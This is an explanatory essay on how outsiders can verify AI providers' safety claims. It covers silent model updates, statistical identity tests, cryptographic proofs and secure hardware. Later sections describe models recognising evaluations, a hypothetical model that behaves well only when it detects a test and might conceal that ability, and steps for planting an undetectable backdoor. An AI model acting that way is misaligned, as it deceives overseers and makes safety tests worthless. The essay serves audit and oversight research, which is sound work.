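The company may not know that its system has changed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recount in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok on three occasions in 2025. In the same year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

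### Family names, aliases and snapshots

A *family name* such as "GPT-5" covers a whole product line. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model. An *alias* is a name that the developer points at one snapshot and may later point at another. Businesses whose software uses a model through its *API*, the connection that a developer offers to other programs, have to enter one of these names. Many choose an alias so that their software gets each new version automatically.

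The model behind an alias can change repeatedly. The Chinese developer's *DeepSeek Change Log* (2026) lists ten successive models behind the alias "deepseek-chat" between May 2024 and December 2025, from V2-0517 to V3.2. Two of the switches, in September 2025, were a week apart. In April 2026 the alias led to an eleventh model, V4-Flash, and DeepSeek announced that it would retire the old name in July. The new name, "deepseek-v4-flash", isn't tied to a fixed version either, although it looks like one. DeepSeek put a retrained model behind it on 31 July, and in September temporarily redirected it to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture.

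DeepSeek announced all of these changes, so a careful customer could follow them. But the entries for "deepseek-chat" mostly describe improvements in coding, mathematics and writing, and none gives a refusal rate. A customer who had relied on a safety test from 2024 would have learned that the test was out of date, but not whether the new model was safer or more dangerous.

A fixed model name can help, but it may not cover the whole system. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID such as "claude-sonnet-4-6", which is a snapshot even though it contains no date. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may still change. A refusal rate depends partly on those classifiers, so a customer using the same ID all year could get a different rate in December than in January. OpenAI also offers snapshots, alongside an alias called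 "chat-latest" that points to the newest model in ChatGPT for paying users. OpenAI updated this alias on 6 August 2026, according to its *Changelog*, and again on 7 October. It recommends its GPT-6 models instead for products that other businesses build.

### Can an outsider connect an evaluation to a service?

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, investigated how much of this customers can find out. They define a *silent update* as a change that materially affects how a system behaves towards its users and that the company does not publicly disclose. Their study, from August, covers nine developers that offer their own models and seven *hosts*, companies such as Amazon that run other developers' models. Abraham and Bucknall put 29 questions about each developer and answered them only from documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. These are some of the results for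 the nine developers:

| What the developer does | Number out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Gives its models names with a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents names that customers can use to fix a snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias leads to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot in its safety evaluation | 1 |
| Lets an outsider link a response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |

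Seven of the developers also run a chatbot, and none discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses. This matters for the 99% claim, which is about a public service.

One person scored all the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score. The co-author did not score the companies independently, so another rater might have changed some of the middle scores by one or two points. The zero in the last row is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples wherever every company had scored zero. That zero reflects only what outsiders can check, so a company that scored it may still keep perfect records internally.

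They also tried to follow the chain of custody from each developer's latest safety evaluation to the service. The chain is complete if the document names a unique version, customers can still reach that version, and the method is clear enough for somebody else to repeat the test. Otherwise they classed the version as unspecified or inaccessible, or the method as underspecified. They found no complete chain at any of the nine developers.

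OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers could call a snapshot named "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card does not specify which snapshot got the scores. Anthropic came closest to identifying the version it tested. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some results for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest result is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a danger, but those numbers do not describe the product. When an API returns a model's name along with the answer, the customer has to trust the company that the name is right.

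Customers who get a model from a host also have to consider whether the host has changed the system. By default, Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, discloses how far it has quantised each model.

An outsider could test the service directly instead of relying on documents, but the contract may restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere does so explicitly, while the other five forbid customers to use the service for competing products. A developer could stretch that clause to cover a comparison of models, but would struggle to apply it to a university. In July 2025 Anthropic used such a clause to cut off access for a rival, OpenAI, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

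### How a statistical identity test works

Comparing two services' answers to the same question doesn't show whether they run the same model, because a model normally picks its words partly at random. Switching off the randomness does not solve the problem. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) did so in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and sent 100 questions to several API services and to their own copies of two models. The services' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

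Researchers therefore compare whole collections of answers:

1. Find a reference, a system that you trust to run the right model.
2. Ask it each of several questions many times and count the answers.
3. Ask the service the same questions with the same settings.
4. Calculate how far apart the two sets of answers are.
5. Work out how often a gap this large would arise by chance if both sets came from the same model. If the answer is below a limit set beforehand, usually 5%, conclude that the two systems differ.

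Suppose you ask for a random colour 100 times. The reference answers "red" 70 times and "blue" 30 times, while the service gives 50 of each. If they were the same system, the best estimate would be 60 and 40 for both. A standard measure of the gap, the chi-squared statistic, adds up the squared differences from that estimate, each divided by the expected count:

10²/60 + 10²/40 + 10²/60 + 10²/40 ≈ 8.3

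A model compared with itself would produce a gap that large only about 0.4% of the time, so the two systems very probably differ. If the service had answered "red" 65 times, chance would produce the smaller gap about 45% of the time, and the test would have found no evidence of a difference.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use almost the same method to check *relays*, which resell access to many companies' models. They ask five simple questions, such as choosing from a list of numbers or colours, 50 times each, and compare the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers per question. They tested 16 current models, substituting each one for each of the others. For the four models they studied most closely, the test reached the right verdict in over 99.5% of cases, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. However, 15 of every 16 cases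 involved an impostor, so the test could be this accurate overall even if it wrongly accused nearly 8% of honest services.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare longer texts. In their main experiments, models continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia, about ten times each, and the test counted the positions at which two continuations of the same snippet had the same token. The distance between the systems is

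(average match within the reference) + (average match within the service) − 2 × (average match between the two)

If two answers match at 12 positions on average, whether they come from the same set or different sets, the distance between the sets is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If answers from different sets match at only 9 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether 6 is larger than chance would produce, an auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random sets and count how often the distance between them is at least 6.

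With this small sample, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as a completely different model would have. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The researchers disclose this in the paper, and their code is public, so readers who doubt the results can repeat the work.

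### Who supplies the reference?

An auditor of a Llama service can download the weights and run a reference copy. For a model whose weights are secret, the only reference is the developer's own API, which is enough to catch a dishonest reseller but not a developer who serves the wrong model everywhere.

The laboratory in the opening example can avoid this problem by asking the colour questions while it has access to the system under test, storing the answers, and asking again later through ordinary accounts on the public service. The reference answers then come from the tested system itself, so nobody has to trust the company's label. But the laboratory must use the same system prompt and settings both times. Miao and colleagues ran their test on models after changing their configuration in 26 ways without changing the models themselves. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the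 time after mild changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek's model passed at most 1% of the time after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case. A failed test therefore shows that something is different, but it could be anything from a swapped model to one new sentence in the instructions.

Auditors can also compare a service with its own past behavior, which requires no outside reference. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. Even with randomness set as low as possible, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to its weights is enough to break the tie. If the two words are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same word three times in a row with probability 1/4. It will do this on all five of an auditor's prompts less than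 once in a thousand attempts, so that result suggests the model has changed.

Daily checks of 53 commercial services over 23 days found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year. But a larger search found suitable prompts for only 78% of 131 services, and the method reacts to harmless changes as well as dangerous ones. It is best used to alert an auditor when to test again.

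Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An auditor who runs a test with a 5% error rate every day will get about 18 false alarms a year from a service that never changes. The system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) deals with this by adding up evidence over time with a statistic that stays valid no matter when the auditor stops.

### What a match does not rule out

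A service can pass these tests and still differ from the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers, warns that a pass does not certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the samples it used. If a system behaves differently on one prompt in a thousand, an auditor who tries 25 random prompts has about a 97.5% chance of missing all such prompts.

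Retraining is easier to detect than this suggests, because it tends to change a model's output even on unrelated tasks. When Gao and colleagues trained a model a little further on computer code, their test usually detected the difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles. Changes outside the model can affect only certain requests. If engineers switch off the cyber filter, or the router starts sending only questions about hacking to a cheaper model, the service will go on choosing colours exactly as before. The identity test would find a perfect match even though the 99% claim was false. To detect such a change, the laboratory has to send new requests for help with cyberattacks.

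A provider can also mix models. Cai and colleagues found that when a quantised version supplied 20% of the answers, the test from *Model Equality Testing* did no better than chance. In later simulations, Miao and colleagues used their usual 250 requests to estimate the share of answers that came from a substitute to within about 6 percentage points. But they assumed that the relay mixes its models at the same rate for every request. A dishonest provider could recognise an auditor who asks for a colour 50 times and send only those requests to the genuine model.

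### Why developers keep changing their systems

Many of the changes companies make to a system without renaming it are improvements. DeepSeek updated one model because users had complained that it mixed Chinese and English, and another update made tasks faster and cheaper to complete. Some changes are urgent. If attackers find a way past the company's cyber filter on a Friday, customers are better off if the company fixes it that evening, before anyone has repeated a 10,000-request test. Freezing the system would keep the March evaluation applicable, but it would also leave the filter vulnerable.

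Other reasons for changing the system mainly benefit the company. Quantisation saves money, and so does sending requests to a smaller model when traffic is heavy, though Cai and colleagues accept that the latter may be well meant. Customers might agree to such changes for a lower price, but they can't if nobody tells them.

### Three proposed remedies

The easiest remedy is for a company to name the exact snapshot in its evaluation report. Abraham and Bucknall show that a host can do more. Replicate labels each version with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record which version a result belongs to. For the 99% claim, the label should also cover the system prompt and the filter, because otherwise a customer may be using an untested system under a familiar model name. But a label is still the company's own statement. Proving that particular weights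 produced an answer takes cryptography or secure hardware.

Abraham and Bucknall also propose three kinds of trigger, to replace terms such as "material change" that current rules leave largely undefined:

- A large shift in ability or in refusals on a fixed set of requests, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable drift in general behaviour would require the company to update its documents.
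- A change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or the router, would require an entry in a disclosure log within a set time.

They don't specify the thresholds, which are hard to set. Suppose the company sends 1,000 test requests after every change and must re-evaluate if the system fails on 12 or more. If the true refusal rate is still 99.4%, about 2% of changes will trigger an unnecessary full evaluation, or roughly one a month at 60 changes a month. But if a change lowers the rate to 98.5%, the test will miss it about 18% of the time. The fixed requests would also have to stay secret or change regularly, like those in any other test.

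The component trigger doesn't depend on statistics, because engineers know when they have edited a filter. It relies on the company to report honestly, but outsiders can partly check the reports with the change detectors described above. If a detector goes off on a day with no log entry, it has probably found either a fault or a silent update. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to the extra work and exposure. Companies have a fair point about detail, because a public description of each change to a cyber filter would help attackers. But auditors would know when to test again from an entry that gave only the date and the component.

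The third proposal is a *safe harbour*, a law that would protect people who test a service in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight, even if the testing breaks the terms of service. Testers would have to be open about their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. They should give notice after the test, so that the company cannot treat their accounts differently.

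## What do cryptographic proofs and secure hardware establish?

An outside laboratory could easily find out which model answers the public if it had the company's weights, but the company won't share them because they are the product it sells. Statistical identity tests don't need the weights, but they can only estimate whether two services run the same model. Two technologies could provide stronger evidence while keeping the weights secret. The company can publish a *zero-knowledge proof*, a file showing that a calculation used particular secret data, or run the model on *secure hardware*, chips that sign a statement about the software they are running.

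### Proving a result without showing the weights

The company starts by *committing* to its model. It combines the weights with a secret random number, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. Nobody can work out the weights from this commitment, and the company can't later pass off other weights as the committed ones. When a customer sends a request, the model answers as usual. The company's software then calculates a proof of this statement:

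the company knows weights *w* and a random number *r* for which H(*w*, *r*) = *c* and F(*w*, *x*) = *y*

Here H is the hash method, *c* the commitment, *x* the request, *y* the reply, and F the procedure that turns weights and a request into a reply. The customer knows all of these, while *w* and *r* stay secret. The customer's computer checks the proof against *c*, *x* and *y*.

An ordinary computer can do this because checking an answer may take far less work than finding it. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying tables of numbers, which mathematicians call matrices. Suppose that table A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), table B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and somebody states that their product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 13). To check this without repeating the multiplication, pick two random numbers, say 5 and 7. Multiply B by them, then multiply A by the result:

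B gives 2 × 5 + 0 × 7 = 10 and 1 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 26

A gives 1 × 10 + 2 × 26 = 62 and 3 × 10 + 4 × 26 = 134

The stated product should turn 5 and 7 into the same two numbers, 62 and 134. Its first row gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62, but its second gives 10 × 5 + 13 × 7 = 141, so the stated product is wrong (the 13 should be 12). For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, this check uses less than a thousandth of the multiplications needed to calculate the product the ordinary way. If each random number comes from a range of a million values, a wrong product passes at most one time in a million.

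A cheat who knows the random numbers in advance can choose a wrong answer that passes. The row (17, 7) is wrong too, but it passes because 17 × 5 + 7 × 7 is 134. The prover therefore has to settle on an answer before the random numbers exist. Zero-knowledge proofs use more elaborate checks of this kind on encoded data, so the person checking never sees the weights. Usually nobody is present to pick the random numbers, so the software derives them from a hash of everything the prover has already stated.

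Cryptographers want such a system to have three properties. *Completeness* means an honest prover can convince the checker of any true statement. *Soundness* means a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker of a false one. *Zero knowledge* means the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. Completeness means something different for a log, which is complete when no entry is missing. A company could remove half the entries from a log and still use a complete proof system on the rest.

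### From small models to 400 billion parameters

A company can prove a model's test score by proving each answer and then the count of correct ones. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) designed such proofs for models with private weights, certifying that a model had reached a stated level of accuracy or fairness. ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024), extended the idea to training. A developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on this data produced these weights. It can then prove that its answers to an auditor's questions are correct, including questions about copyrighted material in the data. The ZkAudit models were image classifiers and simple recommender systems, far smaller than today's chatbots.

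For years the main obstacle was the computation these proofs require. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of published figures, cites a 2025 paper that reported a proving time of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a single processor core. At that speed, proving a thousand-token answer would take almost 42 hours. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still called these proofs infeasible for large models.

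That judgement was soon out of date. In August the start-up Attestable published results for Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which can handle Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. The Attestable figures below come from noze, and most of the FlashProve figures come from Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026). Both systems ran on a single H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip.

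| | Attestable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 31 billion | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active for each token |
| Longest text | About 16,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Tokens proved per second | 53 to 77 | About 110 |
| Size of a proof | About 5 to 8 MB | About 19 MB |
| Time to check a proof | Under 1 second | 17 seconds |
| Can outsiders rerun it? | Not as of 12 August | Yes, the code is public |

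FlashProve is fast partly because Maverick uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, and the proving work grows with the number used. FlashProve also proves requests in batches after the model has answered. The speed in the table is for a batch of 24 requests, while a single full-length request takes about a minute. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens at its batch speed.

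Proving an answer still takes much more computation than producing it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Calculating the commitment takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

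This would be practical for a test of the 99% claim. If the company's model were like Maverick, one H100 could prove 10,000 full-length requests in about 26 hours. The proofs would fill about 188 gigabytes, and a computer checking 24 at once could verify them all in about two and a half hours. The limit of 1,024 tokens is a more serious problem, because an attack spread over a dozen messages would often not fit.

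Proving every reply of a busy service would take far too much chip time, but customers could ask for proofs of a few replies after receiving them. Proving one reply in a thousand would take only about 7% to 10% more chip time. If 1% of replies secretly came from a smaller model, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the company would be unable to prove that reply. This assumes the company can't predict who will ask.

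### Trusting the software that checks the proof

Relying on a cryptographic proof means trusting the code that implements the proof system as well as the mathematics. In *Unfaithful claims*, Sheoran and Wik found coding errors that made six systems accept false statements, though the developers have since fixed the errors. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of ways to establish trust between AI agents and blockchains, describes these proofs as requiring no trust beyond mathematics, which is true of a proof system only on paper.

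To reduce this risk, Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol has all three properties. They also wrote one checker in Lean and a faster one in C++, and the two gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code may not match exactly, so somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified in this way. This is a bigger risk for the company than for a customer, because a fault in that program could leak the weights but couldn't make a sound checker accept a false statement.

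*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a paper about AI agents that build mathematically checked software, concludes that zero trust moves trust rather than removing it. Even Verus, the verification tool the project used, could be made to accept false statements, which is a reason to want a second checker.

### A test inside a sealed chip

Secure hardware uses a different kind of evidence. An *enclave*, also called a *trusted execution environment*, is a protected part of a computer that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter, even on the owner's orders. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues proposed running safety tests in one and built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1. Such an audit could check the company's claim as follows:

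1. The company and the laboratory inspect the test program and note its hash.
2. The machine starts. Before running each piece of software it records the software's hash, in a place where later software can't erase it. Engineers call this *measured boot*.
3. The chip signs the recorded hashes with a secret key that depends on its maker. It also signs a random number from the laboratory, so the company can't reuse an old report. The signed report is the *attestation*.
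4. Both parties check the signature and compare the hashes with their own. If everything matches, the company sends in its weights and the laboratory sends in its questions, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The program runs the test. The enclave signs the score together with the hashes of the weights, questions and program.

With a proof system like FlashProve, the company runs the model itself and therefore sees the test questions, which it could use to train its next model. An enclave can prevent this by keeping each party's secret from the other, and may also suit government tests with classified questions. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes a talk by OpenMined's Koen van der Veen on audits of this kind.

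Companies have begun to use attestation in ordinary services too. noze describes Google's Private AI Compute, which gives a machine its credentials only if its attestation matches Google's internal reference values. By itself, this check assures only Google that the right software is running. An outsider would also need to know the reference values and which software they represent. In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published what they called a sketch of a similar scheme, in which a server releases keys only to a machine whose start-up measurements match the expected values.

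Enclaves cost far less than proofs. Phala's *Google* (2026), a vendor listing, offers Gemma 4 31B from secure hardware at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.46 per million output tokens, with an attestation report and a signed receipt. However, the workshop report explains that current enclave systems are typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale, because those models' weights take up several terabytes of memory.

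### Who could still forge the result?

*Toward Web 4.0* describes secure hardware as shifting trust entirely to the manufacturer. The manufacturer does matter, because anyone who gets its signing keys can forge a convincing attestation for software that never ran. This may not worry a customer in California much, but a rival government could reasonably refuse to rely on a chip designed by an American company.

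But a reader also has to trust whoever controls the building that houses the hardware. Secure chips are designed mainly to resist software attacks, and NVIDIA's description of the H100's protections excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", as noze points out. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract the signing keys of fully updated Intel machines. A company making a claim about its own service has the most reason to cheat, and it often has the machines in its own data centre. The laboratory could instead run the test on a machine in its own building, but then the company would have to trust the laboratory with its weights. A neutral site or a tamper-evident enclosure might satisfy both.

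The code needs inspecting as well. A matching hash shows that the enclave ran the program that the laboratory read. If that program counts half-answers as refusals, the enclave will sign the wrong total. Similarly, a hash of the weights doesn't show how the model was trained. As *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains, outsiders can't retrain a model to check whether they get the same hash. They have to rely on whoever signed the training record, and an attacker who takes over the signing system can produce a validly signed record for a sabotaged model.

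Some researchers want to avoid trusting the chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that the company keep its records and send the verifier only signed hashes of them. The verifier later picks a random sample, and the company must enter those records into a secure environment that repeats the calculations. This is intended as a stopgap until zero-knowledge proofs become practical. Repeating a calculation exactly is difficult because a GPU can give slightly different results when it adds the same numbers in a different order. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg presented a prototype that deals with this problem.

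### What the 99% claim gains

Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware could both show whether the model a laboratory tested is the one it serves to customers, a link that Abraham and Bucknall could not find at any developer. With a proof, the laboratory could publish a commitment to the tested model's weights, and customers could check whether their replies came from those weights. With an enclave, customers could compare the hashes in its attestation with those of the tested model. Any customer who checked could then immediately detect an unannounced change of weights.

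The weights are only part of the service. In the earlier example, the model refuses 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and a filter raises this to 99.4%. A proof about the model alone would support only the 95% figure. To support the 99.4% figure, the company would have to include the filter and the system prompt in the procedure F, or run them inside the enclave, and publish a new hash after each change. The proof would also have to cover the version of the model that the company runs. FlashProve's results are for a four-bit version of Maverick and don't apply to the same model stored at higher precision.

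The company can also prove a lucky score by picking the best of several runs, so it still has to agree with the laboratory beforehand on the number of runs.

A proof about one commitment cannot rule out a second model. The company could use the committed weights to answer the public and give a few customers a version without safeguards on other machines, and every proof would still pass.

### Can a valid proof make matters worse?

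Nobody can prove mathematically that a developer behaved responsibly, so researchers first have to turn this question into one that a computer can answer, which requires assumptions. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris and colleagues examine the assumptions that cryptographic and statistical methods share. They conclude that existing methods contain systematic fallacies, which leave loopholes for dishonest developers. The public then trusts a process that looks rigorous but doesn't deserve that trust. The criticism comes from inside the field, since Paris is writing a doctoral thesis mainly about using cryptography to verify claims about AI.

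Many certification schemes prove how a model did on one fixed set of questions, and readers assume that it will do about as well on similar ones. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider can exploit this assumption by manipulating the training data. In the paper, an attacker could obtain a valid certificate for over 99% accuracy on the audit questions, while the same model scored below 30% on fresh questions of the same kind.

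A company can also prove the wrong statement. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which deals with AI-produced research, distinguishes the claim in a paper, the artefact that a computer runs, and the verdict. A good tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but it doesn't check whether the artefact matches the claim. For the 99% figure, the claim is that the service refuses requests, and the artefact includes a program that classifies answers as refusals. The proof can cover an automatic grader but not human graders, so a company that relies on human graders would have to prove that the service produced each answer and let people read the answers.

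Similarly, a proof about data does not show that the data accurately represent the world. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes the case for using these methods in a treaty between the United States and China, and suggests that one side could be certain that the other had run the correct code on the correct data. That certainty covers only the data the other side committed to, so the proof would still pass if that side left an embarrassing training run out of its records. Kleppmann (2026), launching a research centre for such proofs in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, also objects that cryptography can only relate one number to another. A supplier who wants to prove how a factory made a component, for example, first needs a trustworthy way to turn events in the factory into numbers.

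These examples support the charge of misplaced trust. If a dishonest company can get a certificate as easily as an honest one, by Bayes' rule the certificate shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether the company is honest. A reader who takes it as strong evidence is worse off than one who never saw it. Dishonest companies may want certificates more, because they have fewer other ways to convince people.

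The builders' best reply is that they can repair some of these faults. Luck and colleagues give stricter definitions of security and a general protocol that they prove meets them. For the 99% claim, one safeguard is to have the company commit to its system before the laboratory draws its questions at random. A system that would refuse only 30% of such questions has practically no chance of refusing 9,917 out of 10,000. The same reasoning applies in the example with the numbers 5 and 7, where the cheat succeeded only by knowing the challenge in advance.

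Builders can also say that they promise less than critics suppose. Project VAIL's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* defines verifiability as the ability to prove that model processes are authentic, for instance that an output came from a particular model, and treats the accuracy of the output as a separate matter. People who prefer interviews and expert judgement still need to know which version of the model the experts judged, and a proof can be better evidence of that than a company's word.

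This is a good defence of the technology, but it doesn't protect a customer who sees "99%, cryptographically verified" in an advertisement and has never read the definition. Better mathematics can't fix a badly chosen pool of questions or a careless definition of "refuses" either, because the protocol takes both as given. Paris and colleagues want the field to become more interdisciplinary and to develop non-technical checks alongside the technical ones, which seems right for these choices. In the meantime, an issuer could print on each certificate what it has proved: "The system with this commitment gave these answers to 10,000 questions, which the laboratory drew after the commitment. The attached program counted 9,930 of them as refusals." A reader would then know to ask who had inspected the program and where the questions came from.

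## Can anyone verify that something is absent?

A valid cryptographic proof shows that a committed model gave certain answers. It doesn't verify claims that something is absent, such as that the model never gives dangerous answers, that nobody has hidden a trigger in its weights, or that the company isn't running a second model in another building.

An auditor can sometimes verify that something is absent. With genuine records, an auditor can confirm that the filter was never off in October by checking all 31 days. Most negative claims about AI don't come with a complete list of things to check. For example, nobody can write down every request that users might send or say where all the world's AI chips are.

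### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose a company claims that its model never gives out working attack code, and a laboratory sends it *n* requests without seeing a failure. If the model fails on each request with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with this result is the *p* for which

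(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%, and after 3,000, as high as 0.1%. The laboratory needs about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million. A single failure in that many trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

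No number of trials brings the upper bound on the failure rate to zero, so the laboratory can support a claim that the system rarely fails, but not that it never does. If a service received ten million requests for attack code a day, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean ten failures a day.

Even the bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and attackers undermine this by searching for requests that make the model fail. Once somebody posts one online, thousands of people may send it the next day, and the failure rate jumps although nobody has changed the model. The rate depends on the requests as much as on the model, so three million clean trials with last month's requests are weak evidence of how often the model will fail next month.

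Absence is also hard to verify in AI agents because an agent might do something harmful only on the two-hundredth step of a task, or only when it has access to a real bank account. Three hundred short trials in a mock office don't test for this, so the bound doesn't apply in either situation.

### When the model recognises the test

A test also fails to resemble real use if the model can tell the difference. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the point of the conversation was to get a task done or to assess an AI system. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well on one sometimes did little better than chance on another.

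Their main score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so random guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families they examined.

The exact figures depend on the transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 here, but 0.83 in the earlier experiment that Konrad and colleagues cite. Li and colleagues found that every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and that the writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Their real conversations also came from public collections, which are unlikely to match any company's traffic.

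A model that recognises a test when asked may not notice one unprompted and act on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic that come closer to measuring whether models do this. During behavioural audits, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model then scored how far awareness of the test had shaped a real choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behaviour, so readers don't know how to correct the results.

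A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour, and that Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

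A small calculation shows how much damage recognition could do. Imagine a model that would fail on 5% of real requests but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it never recognised one, it would get through 300 trials without a failure about once in five million attempts. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it fails on only 0.5% of test requests and gets through all 300 about 22% of the time. For a model that might behave like this, the rule of three becomes

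*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × (1 − *q*))

where *q* is the share of tests that the model recognises. With 300 clean trials and *q* = 0.9, the bound is 10% instead of 1%. As *q* approaches 1, the bound becomes useless, because a dangerous model and a safe one would produce the same test record.

Nobody can look up *q*. *EvalDetectBench* scores measure something else, and a model could hide its ability by answering the questions dishonestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. They recommend publishing a measure of test recognition alongside every safety result, so that readers would at least know which results to distrust.

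Evaluators can also try to make tests harder to recognise. One method, from OpenAI researchers, takes a real conversation, removes the last answer and lets the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found traces of the original model even after replacing the last nine messages, though this doesn't show that the new model would notice them. Hua and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This result is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they had trained the model to do, and outsiders rarely have the access to try the method on a commercial model.

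### Triggers that no test can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to find in practice if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In their main example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly wants to sell approvals. It could plant a backdoor as follows:

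1. It trains an honest model and creates the keys for a digital signature scheme.
2. It adds a step that checks whether a few inconspicuous digits of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, form a valid signature on the rest.
3. If they do, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. If not, the honest model decides.

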